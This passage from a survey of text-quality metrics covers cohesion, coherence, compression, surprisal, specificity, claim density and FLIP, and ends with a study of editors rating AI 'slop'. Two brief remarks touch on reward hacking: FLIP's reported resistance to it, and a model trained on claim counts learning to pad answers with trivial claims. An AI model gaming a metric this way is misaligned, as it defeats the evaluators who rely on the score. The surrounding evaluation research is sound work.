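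Text with more cohesive links is not reliably better written. *Enhancing Essay Cohesion Assessment* (Rosa, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) summarises a Coh-Metrix study in which essays with more connectives, more references back and more overlap got lower human ratings for cohesion. In work with TAACO, overlap between neighbouring paragraphs correlated with higher ratings, but verb overlap between sentences correlated with lower ones. Perhaps weaker writers rely on obvious links, while better writers return to a theme over a longer stretch of text. These are correlations across essays, so they don't show that removing connectives would improve any of them.

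The right amount of cohesion also depends on the reader, since links between ideas that help a beginner could be padding for an expert. Foltz notes that people who know little about a subject do best with a highly coherent text, and an eventual aim of Coh-Metrix was to match a text's cohesion to its readers' knowledge and skill.

Length also complicates the human ratings. In one of the Brazilian collections that Rosa and colleagues use, essays with the top mark for cohesion averaged 344 words, and those marked 80 out of 200 averaged 250. A program trained to predict such marks could do fairly well by counting words. As with the essay marks discussed earlier, the longer essays may also be better.

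### Learned scores

Newer measures learn what coherent text looks like. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BBScore*, treat a text as a journey. A trained network places each sentence at a point in space, and the score depends on how far the sentences stray from the straight line between the first and the last. Middle sentences may stray further. For sentence i of T, the permitted variance is proportional to:

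(i − 1)(T − i) / T

In an 11-sentence text, this is 0.8 for the second sentence and 2.3 for the sixth. The model is a *Brownian bridge*, a random path with fixed ends.

On Wikipedia articles about cities, BBScore rated the original above a shuffled version in 83.4 per cent of pairs, and in 78.7 per cent when the shuffling moved blocks of ten sentences. The entity grid managed 85.7 per cent on the first test but only 64.7 per cent on the blocks. When the shuffling affected only one to three windows of three sentences, BBScore got 57.7 per cent, not far above chance. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the score still needs to be compared with human evaluations. They didn't test repetitive text, but an answer that repeats one sentence never moves from its starting point, so the part of the score that penalises straying would be zero.

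*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test. Its measure, CHORD, compares a set of texts with a set of human-written ones. CHORD puts each passage into a prompt that asks a language model to sum up the passage's coherence and the order of its ideas in one word. It records the model's internal state just before the answer, rather than the word itself, and computes the distance between the two sets of states.

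Liu and colleagues damaged 500 human passages in nine ways and also had a model paraphrase the originals harmlessly. A good measure should change more in response to the damage than to the paraphrase. The table compares CHORD with perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the words low probability. Responses are given in standard deviations of the normal variation between two sets of human text.

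| Change to the passages | Perplexity | CHORD |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 0.8 | 25.6 |
| Contradictions added | 1.1 | 84.3 |
| Topic drift | 1.8 | 79.7 |
| Sentences shuffled | 7.4 | 358 |
| Sentences duplicated | 62.4 | 857 |
| Sentences from other documents | 35.9 | 1,082 |

CHORD detected all nine kinds of damage, including the three kinds not shown. It responded strongly to duplicated sentences, which the average cosine would have given a higher score. CHORD measures distance from human writing, and people seldom write the same sentence twice. But none of the nine changes was a restatement in fresh words, a vague generality or a polite introduction, so the test doesn't show how CHORD treats ordinary padding.

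CHORD's ranking of eight ways of generating text with GPT-2, a model from 2019, also correlated at 0.98 with human judgements of which output made sense and at 0.86 with judgements of which was interesting. But GPT-2's text goes wrong in ways that current models' text rarely does. CHORD compares sets of texts, so a developer could use it to compare two versions of a model but not to identify individual padded answers.

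Some papers use "coherence" more narrowly. In *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation*, Garcés Arias (2026) measures it as the average log probability that a language model assigns to the words, and notes that discourse coherence is broader. He tracked how this average changed over the course of each of 250 machine-written continuations. How closely the pattern matched that of human text correlated at only 0.146 with quality ratings, compared with 0.536 for a similar measure based on avoiding repeated phrases. This suggests that raters cared more about repetition than about predictability, although the two raters agreed only moderately.

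### Disorganised speech

In 2007 Brita Elvevåg and colleagues tested latent semantic analysis on naturally occurring incoherence, using speech from people with schizophrenia and from healthy volunteers. On tasks such as word association, the coherence scores separated the two groups and correlated with clinical ratings of disordered thought. In longer samples, the method could help locate where the speech became incoherent.

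Gillinder Bedi and colleagues followed this in 2015 with interviews of 34 young people at high risk of psychosis, five of whom later developed it. A classifier sorted all 34 correctly using phrase length, the use of determiners such as "which", and coherence. With only five cases, the perfect accuracy may be partly luck. The coherence measure was the lowest similarity between consecutive phrases, not the average, so it picked out the sharpest jump in what a person said.

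Jumps of this kind are a different symptom from lack of content. A padded answer has few jumps because it moves from one agreeable remark to a similar one, and its lowest cosine may be higher than that of an explanation that has to introduce a new fact.

Tests that use shuffled articles, damaged passages or disorganised speech all compare broken text with sound text. Barzilay and Lapata acknowledge that shuffling only partly resembles the faults readers meet in machine-written text, so they also collected ratings of automatic summaries from 177 volunteers. But those summaries were often broken too, with sentences lifted out of context and pronouns that referred to nothing. Prose from a current language model is seldom broken in these ways, even when it is padded. A measure can therefore do very well on all these tests without being tested on the comparison that matters here, between a padded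 answer and a concise one that are both coherent.

### Human and model text compared

If model prose were less coherent than human prose, a coherence score might still detect it indirectly. The evidence on whether it is less coherent conflicts, sometimes within one paper. Sheng and colleagues gave six language models the opening sentences of each section of a Wikipedia article and had them write the rest. The table shows how often each measure ranked the human article as more coherent than the model's version.

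| Model | Entity grid | BBScore |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 59.6% | 77.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 36.2% | 83.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 25.9% | 81.2% |
| LLaMA-13B | 32.2% | 81.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 39.4% | 75.6% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 22.9% | 75.1% |

People's articles scored as more coherent than every model's on BBScore, but five of the six models outscored people on the entity grid for the same articles. Neither result settles whether people or models write more coherently. Sheng and colleagues had trained BBScore on human Wikipedia articles, so it may reward resemblance to Wikipedia. The entity grid may favour models that keep the city as the subject of sentence after sentence, while real articles bring in rivers, founders and census figures.

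In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) describes an experiment he ran with Nikolai Ilinykh and others, in which stories by people scored higher than stories by language models. They took 60 stories that people had written about sequences of film images and had five models write about the same images. The score averages five measures: how consistently the story refers back to the same things, how varied the unstated relations between its sentences are, how the topic changes, how long characters persist, and how well the characters match the pictures. People averaged 0.50 and the models between 0.32 and 0.45. With a longer prompt that asked for more detail, the gap narrowed, with people at 0.48 and the models between 0.38 and 0.46. People scored higher on every measure except the match with the pictures.

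The human stories were also harder to predict. Their perplexity, measured by Qwen3-VL, one of the models, was 13.6, compared with 3.1 to 4.3 for the other models' stories. The human stories were therefore both less predictable and more cohesive, which goes against the idea that a writer must give up one to get the other. Language models' prose may be similar across models, which would exaggerate the difference in perplexity. The coherence result also depends on the choice of components. Repeating a point would add little to the variety of relations between sentences, so this score should be harder to raise with padding than an average cosine. Lappin describes the models' stories as often "verbose", with one description joined to the next.

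Scientific abstracts provide indirect evidence. In *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran TAACO on 823,798 abstracts from 2014 to 2023. After the release of ChatGPT, abstracts repeated fewer words from sentence to sentence and used fewer basic connectives such as "and" and "for", which Bao and colleagues interpret as weaker logical connections. But nobody knows which abstracts a model helped write, and replacing "and" with a more exact connective doesn't weaken the logic. *Towards a Linguistic Evaluation of Narratives* also treats a shortage of connectives as a fault in many machine-written stories, though among the student essays, the lower-rated ones had more connectives.

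Semantic similarity between neighbouring sentences rose over the decade. Bao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of less repetition and better flow. It could equally mean more repetition, since restating a sentence in new words raises semantic similarity while keeping word overlap low.

### Drift, lists and missing content

Similarity scores are more useful for finding text that doesn't belong. Foltz reports that the topic tends to change where similarity is very low. An answer that drifts from heating bills to the history of glass would show a dip, and a list of unrelated facts would score low throughout.

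The lowest cosine between neighbouring sentences is better than the average for finding an off-topic sentence. Suppose an answer has 20 sentences, with a cosine of 0.50 between each pair of neighbours. If one sentence in the middle is off topic and has a cosine of 0.05 with those on either side, the average falls only to 0.45, but the minimum falls to 0.05. A person would still have to read the sentences around the low value, because a legitimate change of subject or a list of ten good but separate tips can produce the same dip.

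Comparing each sentence with the question, instead of with the sentence next to it, would detect an answer that is consistent but off topic. It would still miss vague sentences that stay on topic, such as the one about fuel costs and their "closely connected factors".

Cosines come closer to measuring substance when someone has specified what the text should contain. Foltz describes an experiment in which 24 students read 21 texts about the Panama Canal and wrote an essay. Four history instructors marked the essays, and each chose the ten most important sentences in the texts. The program compared every sentence of an essay with the closest of those ten and averaged the results. Its scores had correlations of 0.24 to 0.63 with the instructors' marks, while the instructors' marks had correlations of 0.37 to 0.77 with each other. But an essay that repeated one of the ten sentences over and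 over would have received a perfect score.

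## Other measures: repetition, predictability, specificity and counted claims

Several other measures detect kinds of emptiness that idea density and coherence miss. One is compression, since an ordinary file-compression program will greatly shrink an essay that repeats one sentence over and over. Each measure detects a different kind of emptiness, and only some take the question into account.

### Repetition

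Programs such as gzip shrink a file by storing a repeated string once and pointing back to it wherever it recurs. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which compares ways of measuring repetition, joins all of a model's answers into a single file and calculates:

compression ratio = size of the original file / size of the compressed file

A file that compresses from 1,000 kilobytes to 400 has a compression ratio of 2.5, and a higher ratio means more redundancy. Some papers instead divide the compressed size by the original size, so a lower figure means more redundancy.

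Pooling the answers lets the ratio pick up stock phrases that a reader of a single answer wouldn't notice. A related score, self-repetition, counts them directly. A program counts how many other answers contain each four-word phrase in an answer, adds up the counts and takes the natural logarithm of the total plus one. If one phrase occurs in 99 other answers and the rest occur nowhere else, the score is log(100), or about 4.6.

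*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) counts repeated grammatical patterns, called templates, instead. "A careful and thorough approach" and "a broad and detailed overview" share no content words, but both consist of an article, an adjective, a conjunction, another adjective and a noun. The paper divides the average number of templates in a text by the average number of words, because longer texts have room for more of them.

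Length also distorts the compression ratio. Full news articles, which averaged 452 words, had a ratio of 2.62, while their first three sentences had a ratio of 2.37. When the researchers cut every text to the length of the shortest summary, the two ratios were almost identical, at about 2.27. A developer comparing long answers with short ones could therefore mistake length for redundancy. Cutting the texts to equal length avoids this but discards the ends of long answers, which may contain much of the padding.

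*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) found that essays were more compressible when people wrote them with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* later reported compression ratios of 3.06 for essays written with InstructGPT, 2.94 with the older GPT-3 and 2.90 without help. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the average essay had 370 to 375 words in all three groups. The higher ratio shows that the InstructGPT essays shared more wording, but each could still have had plenty of content.

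Both methods also miss points repeated in different words. The invented answer that makes the same point about loft insulation three times doesn't repeat any four-word phrase, and neither does the empty sentence about fuel costs. But a list of savings for 20 types of house would compress well because its lines share wording, even if every line contained new information.

### An audit of machine-extracted records

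A redundancy figure can also mislead readers about where the repetition came from. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, examined 2.51 billion tokens (words or parts of words) that a language-model system had produced from 167,034 patient histories. They classified 79.4 per cent of the output as redundant, the sum of the first two rows below.

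| Part of the output | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Copies of the patient histories | 67.5% |
| Model-written text that recurs across records | 11.9% |
| Identifiers and fixed labels | 9.7% |
| Unique text | 10.9% |

Most of the redundancy came from the storage format, which attached source text to each extracted item. The average history appeared about 43 times in one patient's records. The model didn't write those copies, so 79.4 per cent doesn't measure how much it repeated itself. A better measure is 64 per cent, the share of the model's own free text that duplicated text elsewhere in the output.

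Even this partly reflects the task, because the system required the model to follow fixed formats. About 71 per cent of the text in its recommendations was duplicated, but its summaries, one for each patient, had almost no duplication. A repeated recommendation isn't necessarily empty, since two patients may need the same advice.

Lazem and Teahan checked their classification with four compression programs, which had no information about where the text came from. The whole output compressed 2.7 to 4.7 times better than the unique part. The unique part still shrank by 78 to 88 per cent, and the summaries by 81 per cent. Prose compresses well partly because its words and phrasing are predictable, so the percentage by which a text shrinks does not equal the percentage that is redundant.

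Lazem and Teahan trained one copy of a medical language model on the raw output and another on the same amount of text without duplicates. The second copy was better at recognising disease names, scoring 0.701 against 0.672 on one test and 0.617 against 0.603 on another, where 1 is perfect. The gains are small, but they suggest that the model learned less from the repeated text.

### Predictability

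Language models can measure predictability word by word. The *surprisal* of a word is:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word, given the words before it)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. *Entropy* is the average surprisal of all the words that could come next, weighted by their probabilities, so it measures the model's uncertainty before the next word appears.

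Researchers disagree about whether more of either means more substance. *Glitter* (2026), which describes a tool for assessing the readability of official documents, notes that low-entropy text is easier to follow but may be less informative, because low entropy often reflects redundancy. Shaib and colleagues took the opposite view in their study of AI "slop", calculating entropy with GPT-2 and interpreting a higher average as lower information density. Their appendix doesn't explain this choice in detail, but one possible reason is that a vague sentence can continue in more ways than a specific one.

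Neither interpretation works in general, because surprisal measures information about words, and only some of that is information about the world. If a sentence gives the saving on a heating bill and a model considers 64 figures equally likely, the actual figure has a surprisal of 6 bits, and the reader learns the size of the saving. If a sentence calls insulation "vital" when "crucial", "essential" and "important" were just as likely, that choice has a surprisal of 2 bits, but the reader learns almost nothing from it.

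High surprisal can also come from mistakes. A wrong figure can have the same surprisal as the right one, and a random word would usually have more than either. Low surprisal is ambiguous too, because a fact the model learned in training may be new to the person who asked. Some developers nevertheless select training text for low perplexity, or low average surprisal. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) object in *propella-1* that such filters penalise useful but unconventional text, while "fluent nonsense scores well".

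*Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) tested how strongly language models expect a word when the context leads people to expect something informative. It reports that surprisal did not align with informativity, which is another reason to be cautious about using surprisal to measure substance.

Other researchers measure how evenly a text spreads its surprisal. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) gives two formulas. For n words with surprisals s₁ to sₙ and an average of m:

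local unevenness = [(s₂ − s₁)² + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁)²] / (n − 1)

global unevenness = [(s₁ − m)² + … + (sₙ − m)²] / n

Four words with surprisals of 2, 4, 2 and 4 bits have a local score of 4 and a global score of 1. In the order 2, 2, 4, 4, the global score stays at 1 but the local score falls to 1.3, because the surprisal changes only once.

Shaib and colleagues treat an uneven spread of information across words as another possible sign of slop. But a text with 1 bit in every word is just as even as one with 8, so evenness can't measure how much information a text contains, and the theory behind it doesn't require it to. In the definition that *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) quotes, people choose "between several variants to encode their message". These variants all carry the same message, whereas padded and substantive answers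 contain different ones.

The same paper found that surprisal became more uniform when the model also received the picture that a text described. A question may similarly change the surprisal of an answer, so any score should come with a note of whether the model received the question. Calculating surprisal with and without the question could also help distinguish relevant answers from platitudes. The words of a relevant answer should become more predictable once the model has the question, while those of a platitude that fits any question should change less.

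### The argument from phrase counts

*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) uses measurements of repetition to argue that people express more ideas than models in the same number of words. It compares a human collection and a model collection of about 8 million words each. The number of different four-word phrases was 88.7 per cent of the total number of four-word phrases in the human collection and 68.8 per cent in the model collection.

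Massaro then imagines two simple programs that continue a text by copying phrases, each from a different collection. The program with the human phrases could generate more distinct sentences. Massaro makes the "coarse assumption" that different sequences of words make different claims, and concludes that the human collection must contain more content.

The counts are good evidence that the model text was more repetitive, but the assumption is too coarse to support the conclusion. The answer that makes one point about loft insulation three times would score 100 per cent, because it never repeats a four-word phrase. Words in random order would also score close to 100 per cent, though they make no claims.

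The collections may also differ in subject, with the human texts covering a wider range. The model text came from a variety of models answering a number of prompts. If several models answered the same prompt, their answers would share phrases even if each was full of content. Individual stock phrases also make up little of the text. "One of the most" occurred 2,787 times in the model collection and 870 times in the human one, but even in the model collection it made up only 0.14 per cent of the words.

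Massaro also compares a memoir that ChatGPT generated in 2022 with a passage of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*. The memoir scored 75.6 per cent and the Adams passage 98.9 per cent. This result is a poor guide to how current models compare with ordinary writers, because it sets an early chatbot against a celebrated prose stylist. A better test would give people and models the same questions and count the claims in their answers.

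### Specificity

SpeciTeller, which Junyi Jessy Li and Ani Nenkova introduced in 2015, measures vagueness more directly by scoring each sentence from 0 (general) to 1 (specific). Its training data included pairs of news sentences in which the second gives an example of the first, so the first could serve as general and the second as specific. The program uses surface features, such as sentence length, numbers and capital letters, as well as information about the words themselves. In 2019 Wei-Jen Ko, Greg Durrett and Li adapted the approach to tweets and online reviews, without needing specificity labels for either.

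Filtering out vague sentences helped Sirts and colleagues find the expected difference between Alzheimer's patients and healthy people. A specificity score might also separate the two example sentences, since one contains a figure and several concrete nouns and the other has no figures or names.

But a sentence can be specific without being useful. "The loft measured 210 square feet in 1987" is as specific as the sentence about the gas bill, but it wouldn't help anyone spend less on heating. These programs score each sentence on its own, so they can't detect when one is irrelevant, wrong or a repeat of the previous sentence.

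### Expected content

Clinicians who ask patients to describe a picture know what a good description should mention. *Semantic idea density* uses this knowledge:

semantic idea density = number of expected items mentioned / number of words

If the expected items in the sentence about the old gray mare are "mare" and "nose", the score is 2/9, or 0.22. For a standard picture of a boy stealing cookies, researchers have used lists of 7 to 25 items, including objects such as "kitchen" and actions such as "woman drying dishes". Padding lowers the score because it adds words without adding items.

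Sirts and colleagues used a version that doesn't need a list. A program takes the nouns and verbs from all the descriptions and groups those with similar meanings. It then measures how far each word is from the centre of its nearest group:

scaled distance = (distance to the centre − average distance in the group) / standard deviation in the group

Words with a scaled distance below 3 count as expected items. On the picture descriptions, patients averaged 0.380 and healthy people 0.427. One would expect this if patients' speech was emptier, but patients scored higher on the standard count of propositions. Patients also scored lower in free recall of their own lives (0.346 against 0.385).

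The automatic version is convenient, but it comes close to counting nouns and verbs that other speakers also used. For chatbot answers, a better standard would be a list that an expert writes for each question. If the list for the heating question included loft insulation and the size of the saving, the substantive sentence would score 2/12, or 0.17, and the empty one zero. But a bare list of keywords would score higher than either, and a good suggestion that the expert hadn't thought of would count as padding.

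A reference answer can replace the list. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, asked models to explain scrambled four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They scored each explanation's density as the share of its wording that overlapped with a reference explanation, and reduced the score if the explanation was too long. These scores had an average correlation of 0.70 with human ratings of how concise and informative the explanations were.

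To test what affects the score, Kang and colleagues also wrote 400 explanations of each of several kinds. Correct, concise explanations averaged 0.748 and correct but wordy ones 0.493, so the measure penalised padding. But explanations that contradicted the reference averaged 0.561, higher than the correct, wordy ones, probably because they reused many of the reference's words. Kang and colleagues therefore report accuracy separately. One-line definitions are also easier to score against a reference than most chatbot answers, because most questions to a chatbot have more than one good answer.

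### Counting claims

A more thorough method is to count the claims an answer makes. It builds on FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to check biographies written by language models. FActScore splits a text into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and reports the percentage that a trusted source such as Wikipedia supports. Because the score is a percentage of the claims made, it measures accuracy rather than density, and padding an answer with true but trivial claims can raise it.

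Later methods fill some of the gaps. SAFE, from Google DeepMind in 2024, discards claims irrelevant to the question and checks the rest with web searches. Its score also rises with the number of supported claims, up to a chosen limit. Core, from the same year, selects informative claims that don't repeat each other. VeriFastScore (2025) uses a single model trained to extract and check claims together, which makes the process several times faster.

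Combining these steps and dividing by length gives a measure of substance:

claim density = number of distinct, true and relevant claims / number of words

The sentence about loft insulation makes three claims: the house has loft insulation, the insulation cut the gas bill, and the saving was 210 pounds a year. The sentence about fuel costs makes four: many factors shape fuel costs, the factors differ, they are closely connected, and considering them carefully is often important. A finer division would also count the claims that the house uses gas, that the factors are connected, and that the importance is deep. The table assumes all the claims are true.

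| What counts | Substantive sentence | Empty sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 3/12 = 0.25 | 4/19 = 0.21 |
| All claims, divided more finely | 4/12 = 0.33 | 6/19 = 0.32 |
| Only claims that help someone spend less on heating | 3/12 = 0.25 | 0/19 = 0 |

Before the relevance check, the two sentences have almost the same density. Removing duplicates and checking the facts makes no difference, because the empty sentence's claims are distinct and hard to dispute. If the saving had been 90 pounds, the fact-check would even lower the substantive sentence's score to 2/12, or 0.17. Only the relevance check separates the sentences clearly, and only if its standard is strict. If it accepted any claim about fuel costs, it would keep all four claims in the empty sentence.

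The guide that Shaib and colleagues gave their copy-editors contains a similar case, in which a reply to someone who wants to improve a marathon time includes a sentence about how running benefits the heart, mood and weight. These claims may be true and on topic, but they wouldn't make the runner faster. In practice, a language model usually checks the claims, so claim counting has some of the same weaknesses as LLM judges, though it limits the model to narrow questions whose answers a person can inspect. A model trained on the count could still learn to add trivial claims.

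### Ratings from trained models

The simplest way to get a density score is to ask a model for one. Idahl and colleagues trained three small models, called propella-1, to label documents for use as training data. The models label 18 properties, including information density, which they rate on a five-step scale that compares useful content with redundancy. The labelling instructions run to about 8,000 words and define patterns of repetition such as copied passages and circular reasoning. Unlike a compression program, a model that follows them could recognise a point repeated in different words.

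Larger language models supplied nearly all the labels for training. Idahl and colleagues then tested the models on 3,000 documents, using labels from Gemini 3 Pro as the standard. The largest scored 0.779 overall, where 1 is complete agreement, but this figure covers 17 of the properties, not just density. The result shows that a small model can reproduce a large one's labels with less compute, but not that readers would find the high-density documents more informative. The scale also rates a document without considering the question it should answer, so a dense answer to the wrong question could get a high rating.

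FLIP, by contrast, depends entirely on the question. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, give a language model an answer without its question and ask it to infer the instruction that most plausibly led to the answer. They then compare the guess with the real question:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of words in the guess that occur in the real question, and recall is the share of words in the real question that occur in the guess. Suppose the question was "How can I spend less on heating?" Given the substantive sentence, a model might guess "How much can loft insulation save on heating?" Four of the guess's eight words match four of the question's seven, for a score of 0.53. Given the empty sentence, it might guess "What affects the price of fuel?", which shares no words with the question and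 scores zero.

This approach is well suited to detecting vagueness, because a claim that fits many questions gives few clues to which one was asked. It is less reliable when two questions mean the same thing in different words. For example, "Reduce my energy bills" shares no words with the heating question. An answer that restates the question should also be easy to trace back to it, even if it says little else. However, Wang and colleagues report that FLIP resists common forms of reward hacking.

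In tests, 13 small models used FLIP to pick the best of four answers. On a set that tests whether answers stay on topic, they averaged 59.6 per cent, compared with 27.3 per cent for the best of three ways of asking them to judge the answers directly. On factual accuracy they averaged only 27.9 per cent with FLIP, when guessing would give 25. A model would infer the same question from a wrong figure for the gas bill as from the right one. The tests left out one-word answers, which contain too little to infer a question from, and unsafe requests that a model should refuse. They also didn't isolate vague answers that stay on topic, so FLIP's value against vagueness is still a conjecture.

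### What each measure needs

The measures differ in whether they use the question and in how much work they take.

| Measure | Uses the question? | What it needs besides the answer | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression and repeated phrases | No | Other answers of similar length | Very low |
| Surprisal | Only if the model receives it | A language model | One reading by the model |
| Sentence specificity | No | A trained classifier | Low |
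| Semantic idea density | Through the list | Expected items for each question | Low once the list exists |
| Claim density | In the relevance check | A source of facts and a language model | High |
| propella-1 | Not for its density scale | A small trained model | About 10 GPU-hours per million documents |
| FLIP | Yes | A small language model | One short guess per answer |

Some ways of measuring repetition also take a lot of computation. Scores that compare every text with every other need about 1.25 billion comparisons for 50,000 texts. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* estimates that these scores would take 48 to 800 hours on data of roughly that size, and recommends compression partly because it is much faster.

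Claim density is the most informative measure here for a single answer, but it takes the most model requests. Splitting an answer into 30 claims takes one request, and checking each claim separately for relevance and truth takes 60 more, not counting any web searches. That is manageable for a few hundred answers, but Wang and colleagues trained a model on 12,000 prompts with eight answers to each. Checking all 96,000 answers this way would take almost 6 million requests, compared with 96,000 for FLIP.

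## How well the measures agree with expert readers of model text

A density score or a claim count is useful only if it picks out the answers that careful readers find empty. In their study of AI "slop", Shaib and colleagues had professional editors mark faults in news articles and in answers to search questions, then tried to predict the editors' verdicts with automatic measures and language models.

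### What the editors marked

The list of faults came from the survey of 19 people, 11 of whom already knew the word "slop" from discussions of AI. Shaib and colleagues sorted the definitions into codes and merged overlapping codes, which left seven.

| Code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Density | Many words with little information, including generic statements that would fit almost anywhere |
| Relevance | Content that doesn't address the question or task |
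| Factuality | False or misleading claims |
| Bias | One-sided claims, or no point of view where the text needs one |
| Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns |
| Coherence | Poor organisation, or an argument that is hard to follow |
| Tone | Wordiness, jargon, unnatural phrasing or an unsuitable voice |

Several of these codes cover emptiness. Vagueness falls under density and repetition falls under structure. An editor could mark padding either as low density or as wordiness, which falls under tone.

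Five copy-editors first tried out the codes on 20 texts. They disagreed mostly about what the terms meant and how much to mark, rather than which passages were at fault. Shaib and colleagues kept three of the five, each with 15 to 30 years' experience. Each of the three read 71 news articles, averaging 871 words, and 41 answers, averaging 55 words. The three had 45 articles and 10 answers in common, so that the researchers could compare their judgments.

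Language models wrote the answers, but people wrote some of the news articles. Others were versions of the same stories written by models, which were sometimes told to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. The results therefore apply to poor text in general, not just poor text from models.

### How far the editors agreed

The editors tended to highlight the same passages. The average overlap between two editors' highlighting was between 0.64 and 0.80, where 1 is complete overlap. This measure is generous because it scores 1 wherever neither editor highlighted anything.

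They agreed much less on what was wrong and on whether a text was slop overall. Shaib and colleagues report two statistics, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, which both have the form:

agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They differ in how they estimate chance agreement, which matters a great deal when a fault is rare.

| Editors | Density, AC1 | Density, kappa | Slop overall, AC1 | Slop overall, kappa |
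|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.07 | −0.12 |
| First and third | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Second and third | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For all three editors together, the AC1 for density is 0.55, above the 0.5 that Shaib and colleagues use as the threshold for dependable labels. But that value comes mostly from the first two editors, who rarely marked low density. The published figures fit a pattern in which one of them marked it in three of the 55 shared texts, the other in two, and both in only one. In that pattern, they gave the same answer on 52 texts, or 94.5 per cent. Their kappa is low because, with so few marks, its formula puts chance agreement at 91.3 per cent. Their AC1 is close to the maximum because its formula puts chance agreement at 8.7 per cent.

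The third editor marked low density in about half of the texts, while the other two marked it in about one in twenty. The three agreed fairly well by one statistic, but mainly because the other two agreed that most texts had nothing to mark. An automatic measure can't match all three editors when their rates differ this much.

The overall verdict is an even worse target. When kappa is zero, even a program that perfectly reproduced the first editor's verdicts would match the second's no more often than chance. Agreement was somewhat better on news alone, where kappa for the first and third editors reached 0.29.

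The editors gave their overall verdict before they marked any faults, and each had to decide how to weigh seven kinds of fault against each other. Two people could agree about every padded sentence in an article and still disagree about whether the article was slop, so disagreement over the verdict doesn't mean that emptiness is only a matter of taste.

### Which faults went with a verdict of slop

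Across all the texts, each of the seven codes made a verdict of slop significantly more likely. Irrelevance had the largest coefficient, at 0.06, followed by low density and poor tone at 0.05 each. These coefficients are too close to rank the three codes, but they suggest that the editors' idea of slop included emptiness as well as clumsy writing and mistakes.

The significant codes varied with the kind of text. In news articles, they were coherence, tone, density, relevance and bias. In answers to search questions, factual errors and structural faults mattered most. Shaib and colleagues suggest that density and relevance mattered less there because the answers were so short.

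The editors also differed among themselves. Low density in news articles was the only code that significantly predicted the second editor's verdicts and one of four that predicted the first editor's. No code significantly predicted the third editor's. The two editors who seldom marked low density seem to have considered it a serious fault, while the third marked it often but apparently didn't judge a text badly for it.

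The instructions may have strengthened all these links, including the correlation of 0.63 between the number of highlighted passages and the overall verdict. The guide told editors to decide whether a text was slop and, if so, to highlight its faults, although they could also highlight faults in texts they hadn't judged to be slop. An editor who had just called an article slop therefore had a reason to look harder for faults.

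### What the automatic measures predicted

Shaib and colleagues report how well programs predicted the verdict using *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a program scores a randomly chosen slop text higher than a randomly chosen text that isn't slop. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

Suppose three slop texts score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and two good texts score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a slop text with a good one. The slop text scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

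The researchers tried several sets of features: vocabulary and word length, sentence structure, the automatic measures they had matched to the codes, and all of these together. Sentence structure did best, with an AUROC of 0.64 (± 0.06) from one statistical method and 0.68 (± 0.09) from another. On news alone, the measures matched to the codes did best. Because the ranking changes with the kind of text, it is a poor basis for choosing one measure for every chatbot answer.

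An AUROC of 0.68 is better than chance but not good enough for sorting individual texts. If the scores of slop and other texts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the slop also flags about a quarter of the rest. In 100 texts of which 35 are slop, that threshold would flag about 17 slop texts and 16 others, and miss about 18 slop texts.

When the paper matches codes to measures, it lists five codes as significant. Three of them have no reliable automatic measure, which is one reason for the modest result. Shaib and colleagues relied on human readers for relevance, coherence and tone. The lack of a measure for relevance is especially damaging because irrelevance was the strongest predictor.

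Shaib and colleagues describe idea density as one of two ways to measure density, but they list only surprisal as the measure matched to the density code and report no separate result for idea density in their text or tables. The study is therefore not evidence that idea density detects slop or that it fails to.

The sentence-structure features give an indirect hint, though, because they include the proportion of words in each part of speech, which is roughly what CPIDR counts before its corrections. A classifier that could weight those proportions freely could have approximated idea density, yet it ordered only about two pairs in three correctly. Idea density alone therefore seems unlikely to do much better, although one good measure can beat a long list of features when there are few texts to learn from.

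In *The Crutch or the Ceiling?*, Susanto, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied compositions by 90 secondary students in Hong Kong who were learning English and wrote with help from language models. An experienced teacher and one of the researchers marked the compositions for content, language and organisation. For the 46 students who used newer models, standard readability formulas gave similar scores to compositions with high, middling and low marks.

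The proportion of model-written words correlated positively with the formulas' difficulty scores (about 0.5 to 0.7) but negatively with the human marks. Weaker students may have copied more, so this doesn't show that the models' sentences lowered the marks. But the formulas' scores evidently reflected the models' long words rather than the qualities that the markers rewarded.

### Asking language models to find slop

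A language model can in principle judge relevance, which the other programs could not measure. Shaib and colleagues gave three models the editors' full guide and asked them whether each text was slop. In the table, precision is the share of a model's slop labels that the human readers agreed with, and recall is the share of the texts the readers labelled slop that the model also labelled slop.

| Judge | Texts called slop | Precision | Recall | Kappa with humans |
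|---|---|---|---|---|
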